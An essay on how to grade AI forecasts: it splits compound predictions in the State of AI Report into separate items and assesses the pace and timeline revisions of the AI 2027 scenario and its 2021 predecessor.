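In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that, within a year, a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents and spending on advertising aimed at such agents would reach $5 billion. The prediction required both, and neither could be confirmed. Another 2025 item predicted that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued the order in December, but no such ruling followed, so the item was graded partially correct.

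Joined conditions are much less likely than they sound. If an item has five independent conditions and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

Therefore, even if an author thinks each condition will probably be met, the prediction as a whole will probably fail. For the whole prediction to have an 80% chance of coming true, each condition would need a chance of about 96%.

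Conditions in a real item are seldom independent. The chance of meeting them all would stay at 80% if they always happened together, and could fall well below 33% if meeting one made the others less likely. Reaching one AI milestone tends to make others more likely, so the chance is usually between 33% and 80%, and the author has to estimate it for the whole item.

Cotra's birthday party prediction has the same structure. The AI has to find a date, write the invitation, keep track of replies, order suitable food, and order the cake and decorations. Cotra said in August that every component seemed to exist but that nobody had seen the whole thing work. A system that gets each of the five steps right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right about a third of the time.

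Splitting compound predictions into separate items also changes an author's score. One reader, who counted a prediction as correct only if every part was right, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20% but expected a higher score from grading each sentence separately. Graders should therefore decide what counts as one prediction before looking at the outcomes.

### One item rewritten

The State of AI Report's 2024 list predicted that investment in humanoids (human-shaped robots) would "trail off" because their makers would "struggle to achieve product-market fit", meaning a product that enough customers want. The prediction includes no amount, source or probability, and it combines a claim about investors with a claim about customers.

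State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* grades its prediction that investment in humanoid robots would decline as a miss, reporting that investment rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The prediction may still have been right that robot makers lacked regular customers, but investors funded them anyway because they hoped that better AI models would eventually make the robots useful. State of AI Report recommends specifying whether a robotics forecast is about technical ability, repeat use by customers, costs or funding.

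Following that advice, the item could have become two:

- Investors will put less money into humanoid-robot companies in 2025 than in 2024, according to the annual funding report of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. Probability: 60%. If the society publishes no comparable figures by 30 June 2026, the item is void.
- By 31 December 2025, at least one company that has used humanoid robots for six months will publicly announce an order for 100 more from the same maker. Probability: 20%.

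The probabilities are only illustrative. A sentence of reasoning would go with them: few customers have moved beyond trials, and investors may lose patience if that continues.

The item about funding resolves no, with a Brier score of 0.36. The robot maker Figure raised more than $1 billion of the 2025 total, but investment would have risen even without that money. The item about repeat orders resolves separately, so a grader can see whether the authors misjudged the robots, the investors or both. If customers didn't place repeat orders but investment continued, the stated reason was wrong.

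### What a bold list is worth

The State of AI Report argues that its 48% score shouldn't be compared to a coin toss, because most of its predictions are about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. Predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing", and the report prefers to be wrong in an informative way.

The AI critic Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect record and attributes it to very conservative predictions and to accepting other people's bad bets. Records like these can be useful, especially when many people believe the opposite. But always predicting little change would also have got many such items right, which is a good argument against ranking people by hit rate.

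Some bold predictions were valuable. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) describes a 2020 prediction that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, would also become the best method for analysing images. They did, and researchers who took the prediction seriously had time to prepare. The page also includes a 2024 prediction that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released one within months. But the page covers only successes, and 23 misses may have misled readers.

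How much readers learn from the whole list depends on what they would have expected without it. About 48% of the items come true, which is odds of 33 to 36. For a reader who would have given each item a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, an item's appearance on the list has a likelihood ratio of about 2.75, so the list is worth taking seriously. The ratio is about 8 for a reader who would have said 10%. For a reader who would have said 48%, the ratio is 1 and the list adds nothing.

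Nobody recorded these starting probabilities, so the claim that most items were unlikely is hard to check. At least five of the 69 items were predictions that little would change, for example that competitors would not significantly weaken NVIDIA's position. Four of these were hits and one was a partial. Without them the hit rate falls from 48% to 45%, so safe predictions explain only a small part of the record.

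When the 2025 list came out, the education company DeepLearning.AI wrote in *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025) that the predictions "mostly seem like matters of course", citing the item about AI agents and a major retailer. That item missed, and only two of the ten were full hits. The predictions were harder than DeepLearning.AI thought, but a list that seems obvious and then mostly fails is not informative in the way it was meant to be.

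A fair test needs a reference forecast made before the outcomes are known. The State of AI Report's website now invites readers to vote on the nine open predictions for 2027, which could supply one if the site records probabilities and publishes the initial values. A panel of outside forecasters would be better, because the voters are self-selected. The State of AI Report would also have to add its own probabilities, which its lists have so far lacked, because a skill score compares two sets of forecasts. Nine predictions are too few for a verdict, but at about ten a year, the new record would be as large as the present one in seven years.

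## Scenario forecasts graded by pace

A scenario is one connected story in which each event helps to bring about the next, unlike a list of separate predictions that can be graded one at a time. The best-known scenario about AI is *AI 2027*, which a small research group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses its own AI to speed up AI research. During 2027, OpenBrain goes from having AI that does all of its coding to having superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at almost all intellectual work.

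Such a story is very unlikely to come true in every detail, because it depends on a long chain of uncertain events. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explained that the team wrote what it thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in details it knew were unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would develop.

The authors grade the scenario by pace. They check whether events are roughly following it, estimate how fast, and move their forecasts of later events earlier or later to match. Marking each sentence true or false would not distinguish a scenario that is unfolding more slowly than forecast from one that is wrong about what happens.

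### Calculating the pace

The pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A value of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. The simplest calculation uses three numbers:

pace = (actual value − starting value) / (predicted value − starting value)

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13, so progress was 0.19 times the predicted pace. Using log-odds instead of percentage points gives 0.16, so the choice of scale hardly matters here.

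How pace is calculated matters more for quantities that grow by doubling. If a scenario predicts that revenue will grow eightfold in a year and it grows fourfold, dividing the actual increase by the predicted increase gives 3/7, or 0.43. But revenue doubled twice instead of three times, which is a pace of 0.67. The second figure is more useful because it can be converted into a delay. At that rate, revenue would reach the predicted level after 18 months instead of 12.

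A grader can also compare a milestone's predicted date with its actual date. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario has the leading company reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which is between 0.33 and 0.5 times the predicted pace.

### The first year of *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put overall progress to the end of 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. Some of the individual results were far from 65%:

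| Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 by the formula above |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | 0.44 |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | A clear rise during 2025 | About the level the authors had assumed for the start of the year | 0.17 |
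| Time horizon at 80% success, against the published graph | – | – | 0.66 |
| The same, against the authors' model | – | – | 1.04 |

The 65% comes from averaging the predictions within each category and then averaging the categories. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule, so they pull the simple average up. If those seven had averaged 100%, the other eight would have averaged 53%. The AI Futures Project has a good reason to prefer the category figure, even though it makes the scenario look less accurate. The group is more confident about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

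The two time-horizon results come from the same data. A published graph showed how fast METR's time horizon would grow if AI automated coding in early 2027, but the curve on it was wrong. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve and 1.04 times as fast as a typical curve from the model itself. A strict grader would use 0.66 because readers saw that curve, though 1.04 is better evidence about whether the model's assumptions were sound.

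Research speed-up had the lowest score in the authors' grading, at 17%. Steve Newman, in his newsletter Second Thoughts, called research speed-up the most important part of the forecast and argued that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came largely from a mistake about the starting point. After they published the scenario, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer over tasks when they could use AI. The authors then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025.

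To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.13 to 1.25, and the authors now believe it rose from 1.03 to 1.15. Measured from the original start, the speed-up rose by 0.02 instead of the predicted 0.12, so the pace is about 0.17. Measured from the revised start, it rose by the predicted 0.12, so the pace is 1. The reply is convincing about the rate of change, but AI was still helping researchers less at the end of 2025 than the scenario predicted. The estimates are rough, since nobody can observe the speed-up directly.

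The scenario's rapid phase starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, or December 2027 and mid-2029. At 84%, the median of the individual predictions, the dates are May 2027 and July 2028, so the choice of averaging method changes the estimated arrival of superintelligence by about a year. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and their model put the 65% dates later, at mid-2028 and mid-2030.

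### A most likely year is not a median

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors were confident human-level AI would arrive in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but his median was 2028, and other team members had later medians. Alexander, who writes the blog and worked on the scenario, suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

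The most likely year can easily come before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the Guardian and others covered its revised forecasts by comparing the old most likely year with a new median, which made the delay look longer. Some outlets also presented a result based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The authors accept some of the blame because they hadn't reported their old medians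 prominently.

### Four revisions in a year

Since December 2025 the project has mainly forecast two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The later milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

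| Update | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder: 2030 | Automated coder: mid-2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 | Automated coder: mid-2030 | New evidence |
| August 2026 | Little change | Little change | New methods, similar answer |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 | New evidence |

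Recent events explain little of the December revision. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) compares the old and new models using Lifland's median assumptions. The date for full coding automation is January 2027 in the old model and December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimated effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated, partly by correcting a bug. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another. Updated estimates of other inputs added the remaining year, only 0.6 years of which came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted.

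About an eighth of the delay came from new information about AI, and most of the rest came from errors found in the old model. Lifland had suspected that the old model contained undiscovered mistakes, so when its median was December 2028, his own was 2030.

In April the forecasts moved the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to faster progress in coding agents. Based on results for newer models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a judgement rather than a measurement, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months, out of a total shift in his forecast of about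 a year and a half.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo thought that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. All three methods gave much the same date, which struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

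### The November update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts most sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates on the team, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In the update, every author thought one would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

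The biggest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the combined benchmark score of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the current acceleration. The part of the speed-up due to AI is then

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7

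By the authors' calculation, this puts AI's contribution five months *ahead* of *AI 2027*.

Both inputs are uncertain. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. The 80% is explicitly a guess, and much of the evidence isn't public. Keeping the 80% but using the ends of the confidence interval gives a speed-up due to AI of 1.4 to 2.4.

Under the project's own model, an acceleration this large by November had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. A forecaster who believed the 4% figure would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24 to reach even odds, and it is doubtful that one uncertain estimate is that strong. The authors instead concluded that the model had probably been wrong and turned to simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these also used data from Anthropic,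 so they are only partly independent of METR's report. In October, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

Other measures give mixed results on how far reality has progressed through the scenario. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026, and Anthropic had passed that by September on Todd's figures. But in a typical run of the original model at the scenario's speed, AI reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In November, the best models could do tasks of about one working week, probably with less than 80% reliability.

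### The 2021 scenario

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He started from the technology of the time, asked what the obvious next step was, and repeated this for each following year.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) marks 35 predictions from its first three years:

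| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| **All** | **19** | **9** | **7** | **54%** |

The published totals for the middle columns, 8 and 6, are addition errors. The predictions were less accurate for later years, as one would expect of a story in which each year builds on the last. The grader was especially impressed by a forecast of how much computing power the largest training run in 2024 would use. All the predictions marked wrong were at least speculative when Kokotajlo made them, so he hadn't missed anything experts agreed on.

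This is the best outside check on either scenario, but it isn't thorough. The grader spent about an hour grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some items were easy to satisfy, such as "the hype is building" in 2022.

The grader counted as one of the most impressive hits the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. But Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, lists it among the things that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models.

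Kokotajlo was most accurate about the order in which the technology would develop. He predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering, and that these would lead to agents and then to AI assistants in 2026. He thinks he was partly lucky with the exact years. His worst errors were about society and industry. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate networks for liberals and conservatives, and new chip factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. He also expected companies to build agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research instead.

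A pace multiplier such as 60% would miss these errors. Events have taken a different path from the predicted split internet, rather than moving toward it more slowly. *AI 2027* has similar misses. It gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but its authors put the real lead among US companies at two months at most. In its mid-2026 section, China's government merges the country's AI projects, which hadn't happened by August.

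### How much a good start proves

The authors graded *AI 2027* themselves, and no outsider has graded it as thoroughly. In March 2026, one reader asked GPT‑5.4 Pro for a figure and posted its answer, 70%, under the AI Futures Project's grading. That is weak confirmation, since the model started from the authors' 65% and adjusted it. But the authors' grading doesn't look lenient, because they kept the unflattering 17% for research speed-up and published a spreadsheet of the quantitative results.

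A bigger problem is that the set of predictions changes. By July they thought the pace was nearer 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%. The August range left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the very low SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Removing expired predictions makes sense for tracking current progress, but it could account for part of the rise.

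The authors also judged most of the scenario's unmeasured descriptions to be on pace, but this judgment deserves less weight. They admit that some descriptions, such as how companies train a model to follow a written set of rules, were already true when they published. Others were vague. For example, one reader pointed out that the scenario doesn't specify how often "frequently" updated models are updated.

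Even a perfect score for 2025 would be weak evidence about 2027. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* contains two stories, one of ordinary progress and one of a sudden leap, and that the first doesn't imply the second. Newman similarly argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect slower, messier change predict much the same events until AI is very capable. If the events of 2025 had a probability of 0.5 under the first view and 0.4 under the second, the likelihood ratio would be 1.25, which would raise a 30% belief in the explosion to only 35%.

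Lifland replied that evidence separating the two views will appear earlier, but that people will have to look for it carefully. METR's estimate is evidence of this kind, because the views differ most on whether AI will greatly speed up its own development. If assessors find the same acceleration at other companies, that will support the scenario's second half far more than the grading of 2025 could.

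Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of the 2021 scenario should raise confidence in the new one. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he answered. *AI 2027* extends fewer years ahead, which makes the forecast easier, but it depends on predicting more technological changes correctly, including AI that keeps learning after training and entirely new designs. In February, Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with high confidence whether the rapid phase would begin in 2027.
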